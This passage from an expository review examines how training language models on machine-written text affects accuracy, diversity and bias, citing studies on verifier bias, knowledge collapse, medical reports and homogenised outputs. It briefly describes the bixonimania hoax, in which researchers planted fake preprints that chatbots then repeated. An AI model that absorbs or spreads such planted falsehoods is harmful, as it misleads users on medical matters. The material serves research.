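and wrong every time if p is above it. This is a matter of majorities. The verifier keeps (1 − p)φ correct answers for every pψ wrong ones, and the two amounts are equal at p*. A verifier that keeps 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones has a p* of 0.75, so the first model can be wrong 70 per cent of the time and still teach a perfect successor.

The sharp switch depends on a successor that always gives the majority answer. A model that reproduces the proportions in its corpus improves more gradually. If half the answers are wrong before filtering, a quarter of those kept are wrong. Filtering the next two generations with the same verifier reduces the share of errors to 10 per cent and then to under 4 per cent.

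This steady progress requires the verifier to reject all errors at similar rates. Suppose it keeps one plausible mistake 95 per cent of the time and the correct answer 90 per cent of the time. The ratio of that mistake to the correct answer then grows by 5.6 per cent each generation. If the mistake starts as one answer in a hundred, it becomes as common as the correct answer after about 85 generations and eventually replaces it. Meanwhile, the verifier's acceptance rate rises towards 95 per cent, so anyone who judged progress by that rate would conclude that the models were improving.

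*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for linear regression. The verifier has an estimate of the true rule and accepts any data point close enough to what this estimate predicts. Each new model trains only on accepted points that its predecessor generated. At first the filter usually helps, because it removes random error. In the long run, the models converge to the verifier's estimate, and a stricter verifier changes only how fast they do so.

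For example, suppose flats in a city really cost 3,000 euros per square metre, and the verifier's estimate is 3,200. A model trained on a handful of sales might start with an estimate of 2,500. The loop raises that estimate past 3,000 until it stops at 3,200. The model is then off by 200 euros, compared with 500 at the start. The same verifier would make a more accurate model worse. A model that started at 3,050 would also end at 3,200, four times as far from the truth as before.

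Yi and colleagues saw the early gains in a small image model trained on 500 real handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of filtered retraining, its digits looked about as good as those from a model trained on all 60,000 images in the collection. Without the filter, its digits got much worse.

How much a verifier helps also depends on where its information comes from. Feng and colleagues trained a small network to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that characterise a matrix. Its answer was within 1 per cent of the correct value on about 20 per cent of problems. When it produced 50 candidate answers, at least one was right 60 per cent of the time, but the candidate it rated most probable was right only 19 per cent of the time, so its own ratings were a poor guide to which answer was right. A successor trained on 10 million unfiltered answers was worse than the original network, while training on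 answers that passed an exact check nearly doubled accuracy.

In the next experiment, Llama-2 wrote summaries of news articles. The best verifier kept the summaries that shared the most words with ones written by professionals, so the standard still came from people. Training on the top eighth of the machine-written summaries gave a higher score, on the same word-overlap measure, than training on all the human ones. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but when it did the selecting, by keeping the summaries it found most predictable, the result was only about as good as a random choice.

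### Graders' taste for machine-written text

Developers increasingly use language models as graders, so a bias these models share could have the same effect as the verifier's bias in Yi and colleagues' proof. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether language models favour machine-written text. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films, and had five language models write their own versions. The same models then chose between two items, one described by a human and the other by a model, when deciding which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy. Every pair appeared in both orders, because many models favour whichever option comes first.

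Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, made the same choices without knowing who had written each text. They saw only the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Item | Writer of the machine version | Chosen by people | Chosen by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
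| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

Models might choose machine-written descriptions for their quality, such as clear writing or useful detail. People should respond to that quality too, so Laurito and colleagues count as bias only the amount by which the models' preference exceeds the human one. By this measure the evidence is strong for products, where people preferred the human descriptions and models did not. It is much weaker for papers and films, where people often preferred the machine-written version themselves and the gaps between models and people are small given a panel of only six. The film test is also weaker because the models wrote their summaries from the title and year alone, so the two versions could differ in content as well as style.

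Critics suggested that the models might simply communicate effectively. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answer in *Reply to Yu et al* that much of the human text was professional work, and that "effective" loses its meaning if the standard is no longer communication with people. They suspect a halo effect, in which a familiar style makes the product itself seem better.

When the human writing is less expert, people and models agree more about which text is better. Yang, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Model Autophagy Analysis to Explicate Self-consumption within Human-AI Interactions*, had six models and fifty paid annotators score answers to questions out of five. GPT-4 gave human answers 2.77 on average and its own 4.56. The annotators also preferred GPT-4's answers, giving them 4.79 on average and the human answers 3.58. In a simulated exam, human judges picked a human answer as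 the best only 9 per cent of the time. Some of the models' preference therefore probably reflects qualities that people value. In a training loop, this strengthens the pull towards machine-written text, because people and models both favour it.

It also matters whether each model prefers its own writing or all of them prefer the same kind, because in the first case the biases of different companies' graders might partly cancel. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this by reanalysing Laurito and colleagues' data. After allowing for how attractive each writer's text was to all the models, and how much each model favoured machine-written text in general, a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected. That difference is within the range of chance, and the analysis would almost certainly have detected an effect of 5 points. All five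 models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 per cent of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and so has a business interest in the answer, but the underlying counts are public.

Using graders from several companies would not remove a shared preference like this. Its cause is less clear. Żatuchin cites a finding by Wataoka and others that model graders give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. If that is the main cause, such graders would also tend to filter out rare content, as Le's filter for probable text did. Chen, Wang and others found that rewriting two answers in the same style removed between a third and a half of graders' preference for their own answers.

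Quality explains more of the preference on tasks with a checkable answer. Chen, Wei and others found that most of the preference strong graders showed for their own answers was justified, because those answers were correct. Models and people disagreed most about product descriptions, which have no answer key. But the five models in Laurito and colleagues' study all date from 2024 or earlier, and choosing a product is a different task from filtering a training corpus. The size of the effect in a developer's own filters is unknown.

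## What happens to factual accuracy

A language model trained only on text learns about the world from what people have written about it. Filters and graders select among the statements that models produce, but most add no new observations. Information theory limits how much models can learn about the world by training on this selected output, although the limit is looser than it first appears.

### The information limit

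Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures in bits how much learning Y reduces someone's uncertainty about X. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to training loops. Let X be the facts in question, D the text that people have written and Z the trained model. If the model learns about X only through D, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

This is the data-processing inequality. The proof counts the information that D and Z together carry about X in two ways:

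I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z)

The bar means "given", so I(X; Z | D) is the information about X that the model adds for someone who already has the text. The model adds none, so this term is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; D). By the same reasoning, if one model writes all the text that the next one learns from, the next model has no more information about X than the first.

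Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be open or closed, which is one bit of uncertainty, and a witness reports its state correctly 90 per cent of the time. The report carries 0.53 bits of information about the bridge. If a model repeats the report with a 10 per cent chance of error, its answer is right 82 per cent of the time and carries 0.32 bits. If a second model repeats that answer with the same error rate, its answer is right 76 per cent of the time and carries 0.20 bits.

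The inequality rules out gains without requiring losses. Li and colleagues expect some loss in practice, but a good deal can survive a single step. *ContinuousBench* (2026) trained models on synthetic versions of a corpus and tested them on facts from the original. The models learned substantial factual knowledge from ordinary synthetic text, but much less when the generator was differentially private, meaning that no single record could much influence its output. Such a generator can hardly pass on a fact that only one or two documents mention, even if its text matches the style of the original.

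The limit also depends on all the human text in the training corpus. If developers keep the original text and add machine-written text to it, the limit doesn't change, and new human observations raise it. Below the limit, a model can draw on more knowledge than any single author it learned from had. For example, if one report gives the date a bridge closed and another lists the bus routes that crossed it, a model that has learned both can infer which passengers had to change their journeys.

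Machine-written text can teach a model useful mathematics without anyone observing anything new, but it can't supply new observations, such as whether a town reopened a bridge last week. Mathematicians learn from proofs, and AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength using only the rules and practice against itself. This seems to conflict with the standard measure of information, by which a calculation with a fixed outcome never creates information. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trace the conflict to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power and so could see every consequence of the rules at once. For a learner with limited computing power, text that spells out the consequences contains structure the learner could not have found alone. They call the amount of such structure epiplexity.

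Information is also different from accuracy. If a model gave the wrong answer to every yes-or-no question, its answers would still contain all the information, because a reader who knew they were reversed could correct them. But most readers take text at face value, and a model trained on those answers would learn the wrong ones.

To gain information, the loop needs an outside signal S that carries something about X that the current model lacks. Li and colleagues write the limit for the next model as

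I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ)

The outside signal S might be the result of running a program or a doctor's correction to a draft. Random variation in the model's output adds nothing by itself, though it provides more candidates to which the signal can be applied. Li and colleagues also count a fixed grader model as an outside signal. Such a grader can restore knowledge that the current model has lost, but if it learned from the same human text, it can't supply a fact missing from that text. A grader that changes along with the loop is even less useful. In ongoing work, Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a grader on its own earlier verdicts. It accepted fewer answers in each round, although the answers stayed the same, and ended up rejecting nearly all of them.

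### Copied errors and false corroboration

People tend to trust a claim more when several sources agree, which makes sense if the sources observed the matter separately. Suppose five witnesses answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are, which has probability

10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ = 0.94

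If all five instead repeat what one witness said, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time. The figure is the same if three give the same copied account, because they always outvote the two independent witnesses. If only two do and the other three are independent, it is 90 per cent.

Copying also makes readers too confident. Suppose two answers seem equally likely beforehand and each source is right 80 per cent of the time. If five independent sources agree, the odds that they are right are 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. A reader who mistakes five copies of one source for five independent sources will be 99.9 per cent sure of a claim that has an 80 per cent chance of being true.

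If n equally reliable sources estimate a number, such as the size of a crowd, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent sources. With a correlation of 0.2, the average of a thousand web pages is about as accurate as the average of five independent ones.

Researchers who treat artificial data as real can overstate the precision of their results. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves that a synthetic sample contains no more Fisher information, a measure of how precisely an unknown quantity can be estimated from a sample, than the real sample it was generated from. Suppose a hospital measures the blood pressure of 100 patients, and a model fitted to the results generates 10,000 artificial patients. A researcher who treated these as real patients would report a margin of error about ten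 times too small.

Pretraining is open to this error because the penalty depends on how often a statement appears, not on how many people observed the event. Suppose eight reporters independently write that a bridge closed in 2019, and two write that it closed in 2018. A chatbot then writes an article giving the 2018 date, and twenty websites publish versions reworded enough that duplicate filters miss them. Of the thirty pages, 22 now say 2018, so the model with the lowest penalty gives that year a probability of 73 per cent.

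In many cases, how often a claim appears is still a reasonable guide to whether it is true, because people who observe the same event tend to agree about it, while their mistakes tend to differ. Human copying has always made this guide less reliable, as the belief about broken mirrors shows. Machine rewriting, which takes little effort, weakens it further, and asking several models doesn't help much if they all learned from the same thirty pages.

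### Models that stay fluent as accuracy falls

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, tested whether a model can lose facts while its prose stays fluent. They used Gemma 3 1B IT, a post-trained Google model with a billion parameters. For each generation they took 8,000 Wikipedia passages of 64 tokens, had the previous model write continuations for 25, 50 or 100 per cent of them, depending on the series, and fine-tuned on the mixture for half a pass through the data. They followed each series for about 15 generations.

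The researchers tested factual knowledge with 100 questions from each of five subjects in MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models. The subjects were world religions, geography, American history, world history and general facts about the world. They listed the possible answers without labelling them A to D. They recorded the model's accuracy, its confidence, and whether it chose the same option regardless of the question. To test fluency, they measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text, the range of words the model used, and how much of its output a classifier judged to be gibberish.

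Keisha and colleagues divide the decline into three stages. At first the model answers accurately and in the requested form. In the second stage, which they call knowledge collapse, the model becomes less accurate but still answers in the requested form and often remains confident. In the third, the text becomes incoherent and accuracy approaches the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The second stage began late in the series when 25 per cent of the training text was machine-written, around the middle at 50 per cent, and early at 100 per cent, where the third stage followed.

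One question gave a passage about Hernán Cortés and asked what motivated the Spanish in America. In the run with 25 per cent machine-written text, the original model gave the right answer, expanding Spanish territory, with a probability of 0.999. The fourth generation still got it right, but the sixth answered "escaping oppression at home" with a probability of 0.94 and added that the text explicitly stated this. Since the question came with a passage, this error may reflect poorer reading as much as a forgotten fact.

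Automatic measures sometimes missed the damage. In the run with only machine-written text, a score for how well the model's responses matched the correct answers rose late in the series because long stretches of gibberish happened to share words with those answers.

The question format also affected measured accuracy. The researchers compared three formats on American history, with half the training text machine-written. Performance collapsed by the sixth generation when the prompt began with three worked examples. It lasted until the seventh with a plain multiple-choice question, and until the eighth with a request for a short answer. The paper's text gives average accuracies of 41, 58 and 72 per cent for these formats, but its graph stays below about 35 per cent, so the order is more reliable than the levels. A model that fails a question in one format but passes it in another still has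 the knowledge, so part of the measured fall in accuracy is a loss of the ability to follow instructions.

In a third experiment, Keisha and colleagues selected Wikipedia passages about religion and tested the models only on world religions. Accuracy fell by 0.054 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.837 for general Wikipedia text. Over 15 generations, the loss is less than 1 point with religious text and nearly 13 with general text. When asked what mudras are, the models trained on religious text answered "hand gestures" up to the twelfth generation, by which time the models trained on general text were describing them as sacred religious clothing. Repeated training on a subject seems to protect accuracy on that subject, but Keisha and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit does not extend to others.

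The study's main weakness is that no run used human text alone. Repeated training on Wikipedia fragments might make a chat model worse at exam questions even if people wrote every fragment, so we don't know how much of the decline was due to machine-written text. The comparison between runs is better evidence, because a larger machine-written share brought an earlier decline. The model was also small and got at most about half the questions right before this training. The paper also lists two different answers to the Cortés question from the original model, even though that model should have been the same in every run.

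A smaller test found no loss of accuracy. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) mixed eight invented facts into a small corpus that was 70 per cent machine-written or artificially repetitive text. A small model still learned seven or all eight of them. Myakala and colleagues attribute this to their design, in which the model saw each fact often enough to memorise it. When they filtered out the most suspicious-looking three-quarters of the corpus, they also lost some of the facts, and the model recalled only five or six.

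### Whether the web has become less accurate

False statements could also build up on the web, where developers collect text to train later models. Dolezal and colleagues tested this on their monthly samples of new web pages from August 2022 to May 2025. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, picked out up to five checkable claims per page, such as dates and statistics. Fifty paid annotators each searched for evidence on the claims from five pages and marked every claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence or having conflicting evidence. The researchers then compared each month's share of refuted claims with its share of AI text.

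The error rate did not rise with the amount of machine-written text, as it should have if that text were making the web less accurate. The correlation was −0.19, so the error rate fell slightly if anything. The p-value was 0.27, meaning that if the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. Most Americans surveyed for the same study had expected errors to increase.

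The result rules out a strong link between the monthly figures but not a moderate rise in errors. With 33 months of data, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.50 to 0.16. A test of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation only if it is at least 0.47.

The monthly error rates were also very noisy. According to a calculation in The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, the annotators checked only about 250 pages, or fewer than eight pages and at most 38 claims a month. If 10 per cent of claims on human-written pages and 15 per cent on AI pages were false, the overall error rate would rise from 10 to about 11.8 per cent as the AI share grew from zero to 35 per cent, while chance would typically shift each month's figure by 5 percentage points. The expected correlation between AI share and error rate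 would be only about 0.1, and the test would have roughly a one-in-twelve chance of detecting it.

A direct comparison of error rates on AI and human pages would have been more informative. Dolezal and colleagues report such comparisons for positive tone and similarity of content, but not for errors. Their measure also leaves out claims that nobody could verify. According to The Decoder, Jonas Dolezal has said that AI may be increasing the number of such claims.

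### Two errors that spread

Individual cases can show how a falsehood reaches a chatbot's answers, which averages cannot. The model may have learned it in training, or the chatbot may have found it on the web while answering. A falsehood on the web can drop out of search results within days if someone corrects or deletes the page, but one learned in training stays in the model until developers retrain or replace it.

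"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase that looks like the name of a laboratory technique. According to Gizmodo's *A Scanning Error Created a Fake Science Term*, it may have arisen when software read straight across two columns of a 1959 paper on bacterial cell walls. A mistranslation between Persian and English brought the phrase into papers from 2017 and 2019, according to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI.

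Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, gave various language models extracts from the 1950s papers and checked whether the continuations contained "vegetative electron microscopy". Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* reports that GPT-3, released in 2020, produced the phrase, that older models did not, and that Common Crawl was the likely source. GPT-3 could not search the web, so it must have learned the phrase in training. Later models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, also reproduced it.

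*A brand new type of glitch*, published by Mind Matters, counts 22 papers containing the phrase, of which one was retracted and one corrected. The count does not show how many authors got the phrase from a chatbot, a bad translation or one another. A language model did not invent the phrase. The case shows that models can preserve an error and offer it to new writers, but it does not show that repeated training creates more errors. In an article also carried by the website Information for Practice, Snoswell and colleagues call the phrase a "digital fossil" and note that filtering it out would also delete legitimate pages, such as their own account of the mistake.

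The second case was deliberate. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, an eyelid condition supposedly caused by screens. The team mentioned it in blogs. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that they also uploaded two fake studies to a preprint server, which hosts papers that have not been peer reviewed. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that the lead author's name meant "the Lying Loser" and that the paper included a statement that it was made up and a thank-you to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

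Chatbots nevertheless came to suggest the condition. When Osmanovic Thunström described the symptoms, they first offered ordinary explanations such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They brought up bixonimania only after ruling these out and hearing about long hours at a screen. According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, three researchers in India then cited the preprints in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal that later retracted it. By the time the paper appeared, a reader could find the disease in preprints, a chatbot's answer and a journal, all based on one hoax.

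Osmanovic Thunström mentions both Common Crawl and chatbots' live access to the internet, and the published accounts do not distinguish between the two. She noticed "immediately" that the systems had picked up the blogs and preprints, which suggests search, since new text usually takes months to reach a trained model. Settling this would have required asking the same models the same questions with search switched off. Either way, the answers depended on what the team had posted and not on any patient, so they did not track a fact about the world.

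### Medical records

Omissions are harder to notice than an invented disease, and in medicine they can matter more, because much of a record's value lies in uncommon findings. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) simulated hospitals whose AI systems train on records that earlier AI systems wrote. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, on 216,307 chest X-ray reports. They then trained four more generations, each starting from the original GPT-2 and using only the previous generation's reports.

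The vocabulary shrank from 12,078 words to about 200. A sample of reports from the last generation contained no mention of a mass, nodule or fracture, and common diagnoses such as pneumonia dominated.

With the larger Qwen3-8B and 1,000 eye-clinic notes, the number of different words more than tripled, from 11,195 to 37,456. But much of the new vocabulary was irrelevant, and terms for distinguishing types of glaucoma became 78.5 per cent less frequent, which a hospital would have missed if it monitored only variety.

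One experiment used a model that writes reports from X-ray images. Each generation was trained on the same 9,781 real X-rays, paired with reports written by the previous generation. The share of reports that were distinct from one another fell from 96 per cent in the first generation to less than 1 per cent in the last. The share that stated "no acute findings" despite a serious abnormality rose from 13.3 to 40.3 per cent. The rate of invented findings stayed at about 20 per cent, so the additional errors were mostly omissions. Including real X-rays in the training data did not prevent these errors, because the reports paired with them depended less and less on the images.

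The precise numbers should be read with caution because the results for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, appear inconsistent. The paper reports in one place that detection fell from 82 to 30 per cent, and in another that the last model found the condition in 95 per cent of images while also classifying 95 per cent of them as normal.

Two doctors independently edited 100 machine-written discharge summaries, covering 25 patients at each of four model generations, until the summaries were fit for use. They rewrote 57 per cent of the text from the first generation, which was trained on real summaries, 65 per cent from the second, and about 88 per cent from the third and fourth. The model was therefore weak even before any machine-written text entered its training.

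Including human text in each generation's training data greatly improved average performance. In a smaller version of the experiment with GPT-2, perplexity on real X-ray reports rose from about 5 to 212 over four generations without human text, but only to 8.2 when a quarter of the training reports were real. Vocabulary still shrank from thousands of different words to 43 with a quarter real reports, or to 93 when the researchers selected machine-written reports that resembled real ones and favoured unusual real reports. A hospital could therefore see an almost normal average score from a model that no longer mentioned most rare conditions.

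He and colleagues acknowledge that contamination may happen more gradually in real hospitals than in their simulation. Doctors in real hospitals also see the patients, so when they correct a draft before it enters the record, they add an observation that the loop otherwise lacks. This protection depends on the doctor noticing what the draft leaves out, and He and colleagues worry that busy staff will approve fluent text without checking it closely.

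## What happens to human viewpoints and to the traits models pass on

The loss of human perspectives is hard to test for because nobody has a list of the views a model should be able to express. Researchers have instead measured how much models' answers vary, since near-identical answers cannot contain many views.

### How alike models' answers are

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, 50 times each, with settings that encourage variety. A separate program converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning. The researchers compared these by cosine similarity, which is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for texts that the program treats as identical. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above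 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to describe a range of phone cases.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar any sensible answers to the same request would be, because such answers share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to different requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but note that this is not a matched comparison. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the models, looking at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was just above 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8, depending on how the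 researchers identified different ideas. In the original study, 61 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Models do repeat ideas, but less than the raw scores suggest.

When asked for a metaphor involving time, the 43 models compared it to a river in 90 per cent of their answers. People have made that comparison since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small trial with paid online workers to get human answers, but they suspected that language models had written most of the responses and did not use them.

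Wenger and Kenett (2025) do include a human comparison in *We're Different, We're the Same*. They gave three creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models, each from a different company. The tests asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, a chain of associated words, and ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. The distance in the table is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so a higher figure means more varied answers.

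| Test | Average distance between people | Average distance between models |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Chain of words | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Unrelated words | 0.82 | 0.67 |

Individually, the models' answers were about as original as people's, so a user who sees only one answer has no reason to suspect a problem. Some of the difference in variety came from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word uses for objects, the gap between people and models halved, from 0.28 to 0.14. Telling the models to be bold and promising them $200 for the highest score raised the distance between their answers on the first test from 0.46 to 0.58, still well below the human figure. Answers that other researchers had collected from people in person, before chatbots were common, varied about as much as those of the 102 participants. The models all date from 2024 or earlier,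 and the short instruction they shared, to be a helpful assistant, may have made them more alike.

Neither study shows why models resemble one another. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data sources and contamination by machine-written text as possible explanations. The way developers grade answers in post-training may also contribute. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers and compared the average ratings with scores from reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training. The scores matched the ratings less closely when people disagreed with one another or thought several answers were about equally good. Part of this drop is statistical, because correlations tend to fall when the items differ little in quality. But a reward model that consistently gives a higher score to one of several equally good answers would still push an assistant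 towards that answer, whatever the training text contained.

### Whether the range of claims is shrinking

If machine-written text were already narrowing what models say, newer models should make a smaller range of claims than older ones. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, tested this on 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. They asked each model about 155 topics in 200 different ways, split the answers into 70 million separate claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. They then calculated

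D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of a model's claims that belong to group i. D can be read as an effective number of different claims. If a model makes 1,000 different claims equally often, D is 1,000. If one of them accounts for half of everything it says and the other 999 share the rest equally, D is only about 63.

The range of claims grew over time in every family of models except Qwen. GPT-5 had the widest range, with an average score of 2,621, but the first 40 or so pages from a Google search on each topic had a wider one, scoring at least 3,110. Larger models made a narrower range of claims than smaller ones.

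This is evidence against a general narrowing so far, but the measure doesn't check whether claims are true, so a model that invents things can score higher than one that doesn't. Wright and colleagues say diversity should be considered alongside accuracy. Developers also changed a great deal besides their training data in those years, and better training could have hidden a small loss of diversity caused by machine-written text.

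Wright and colleagues compared models' claims about topics tied to eight countries outside the United States with the English Wikipedia article and the article in a local language. The claims reflected the English version significantly more in five countries, and the local version significantly more in none. The researchers asked their questions in English, which may have favoured English sources. Even so, someone who asks in English about an event in another country is likely to get the account written by English speakers, and if that answer is posted online, that account becomes more common on the web.

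Dolezal and colleagues looked for similar changes in the web itself. In their monthly samples of new pages, those with AI text had an average score of 0.070 for similarity in meaning, 33 per cent higher than the 0.053 for the others. Both scores were close to zero, so typical pages still had little in common. The difference in tone was larger, with AI pages averaging 0.70 for positive sentiment and the rest 0.34. In months with more AI text, new pages overall were also more alike in meaning and more cheerful. The researchers found no significant link between AI text and uniformity of writing style, although 83 per cent of the Americans they surveyed expected one.

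The comparison does not separate the effect of using a chatbot from the effect of the page's subject. Shops and marketing firms publish cheerful pages about similar products. If they use chatbots more than other publishers do, their pages would produce some of this difference even if the chatbots did not make the text more cheerful. To the extent that the chatbots did, models trained on such text will learn from fewer complaints and objections than people actually have.

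### When models learn from one another

Views can also mix when different companies' models learn from one another's text. Suppose one model learned about a strike from union newsletters and estimates local support at 80 per cent, while another learned from company newsletters and estimates it at 40 per cent. Both developers then retrain on a mixture that is half their own original data and half a pool written equally by the two models. The pool averages 60 per cent, so the first model's estimate falls to 70 and the second's rises to 50. Further rounds don't change these estimates, because the pool still averages 60. The gap between the models has halved because each has learned indirectly from the other's newsletters. If the developers trained only on the pool, both models would estimate support at 60 per cent, which matches neither original source.

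This is a simple case of the linear theory in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026). The researchers also tested the idea on language models by fine-tuning one copy of a small model on books and science questions and another on books and school mathematics problems. In each of 15 rounds, each model completed prompts from its own subject, and both then trained on a mixture of their original data and the pooled completions.

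When half of the mixture was machine-written, the science model learned mathematics from the other model's text. With OPT-350m, its average penalty on mathematics fell from 3.1 to 1.8, while its penalty on science stayed at 3.3. Without the pooled text, its penalty on mathematics rose to 3.5. When the mixture contained none of the developers' original data, the mathematics model got worse at its own subject, and its penalty rose from 1.8 to 2.2.

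The two models also became more alike. In a version with Llama models, the similarity of their answers to science questions rose from 0.73 to 0.88 when half the text was machine-written, and the similarity of their continuations of book passages rose from 0.50 to 0.64. Most of the second rise was not due to the exchange, since similarity reached 0.59 even when the models shared only the human-written books. Convergence is welcome on some tasks, such as arithmetic, where both models should give the same answer. In the strike example, it removes a real difference. New human text could help keep models different, but Vu and colleagues added none after the start.

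Having many different models may be better if they can learn from one another. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small pretrained model. After each round, they pooled and shuffled everything the models had written, then divided it among the models again as the next training data. They ran ten rounds and measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text.

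The single model started best, because it had all the data, but deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 started badly, with each model having a sixteenth of the data, but improved over time. Averaged over the ten rounds, a group of four did best with both OPT-125m and GPT-2. With a larger, 350-million-parameter OPT model, a group of 16 did best. Replacing a tenth of the machine-written text with real text in each round helped the single model most, but barely changed which group size did best.

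Hodel and West suggest that a model can learn from another model's text even when the model that wrote it would learn nothing new from it. They also suggest that once the pooled text is poor, a model that trains on less of it is harmed less. This second effect is unrelated to diversity, and the main experiment can't fully separate it from the first, although the researchers report further checks in which the amount of data alone did not explain the result. The models also differed only in which random slice of an encyclopedia they had seen. Models trained on union newsletters, company newsletters and court records would differ more meaningfully, and perplexity on Wikipedia would not show whether each had kept its own point of view.

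### How the kind of human text affects the loop

The kind of human text also affects how much quality and variety models lose when they train on earlier models' output. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, ran chains of 20 generations on posts from Twitter and Reddit and on paragraphs from Wikipedia. In each generation they fine-tuned a fresh base model, picked at random from four with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They drew the training text from a growing pool, to which they kept adding machine-written and new human text. On one collection of tweets, quality and variety hardly fell when a sixteenth of the added text was machine-written. The losses grew as that share rose, then levelled off once the share reached about half.

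To find out what made the difference, the researchers sorted the human texts into 800 clusters and ran two chains from each. Clusters with more varied wording lost more quality and variety, possibly because they contain more rare words, which repeated imitation tends to lose first. Clusters that started with higher-quality text lost less of both, and clusters that covered a wider range of meanings tended to lose less quality. The clusters also differed in other ways, so these correlations don't prove that changing one property would protect a corpus.

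In another experiment, Kovač and colleagues trained each model on all three kinds of text and asked it to write each kind separately. They then checked whether, for example, the properties of the human tweets predicted what happened to the generated Wikipedia paragraphs. Of 36 possible links within one kind of text, 18 were statistically significant. Between different kinds, only 3 of 72 were, about what chance would produce at the usual 5 per cent threshold. This supports the possibility that models can learn machine-written text as a separate style. If so, many chatbot-written product pages might do little damage to how a model writes encyclopedia articles. However, the experiment measured quality and variety, so it does not show that a false claim or a one-sided opinion would also stay within the kind of text where the model learned it.

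The researchers also tracked political slant in tweets by American senators. They started chains with five mixtures of tweets, from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing, and had a larger language model rate the slant of each generation's output. Strongly partisan tweets on both sides became rarer and neutral ones more common, while the share of moderately partisan tweets hardly changed. Chains that began far to the left or right became less extreme. Those that began moderately left moved further left, and those that began moderately right crossed to the left.

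A pull towards a single point slightly left of centre would explain all three effects. It would also fit the prediction from iterated learning that chains converge to the learner's own biases. The point's exact position is uncertain because it depends on where the rating model places the centre. The chains also produced fewer tweets with the strongest opinions, although no one selected against them. For human viewpoints, this loss matters more than the small shift in the average.

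### The rise in agreeable answers

Cadei and Internò's Narcissus Hypothesis predicts a change in character as well, towards answers that win approval. To test it, Cadei and Internò gathered personality scores for 31 models, released between 2020 and 2025, from earlier studies that had given the models questionnaires designed for people. The questionnaires measure openness (O), conscientiousness (C), agreeableness (A), neuroticism (N) and extraversion (E). After rescaling each trait to run from 0 to 1, Cadei and Internò combined them into a score for social desirability:

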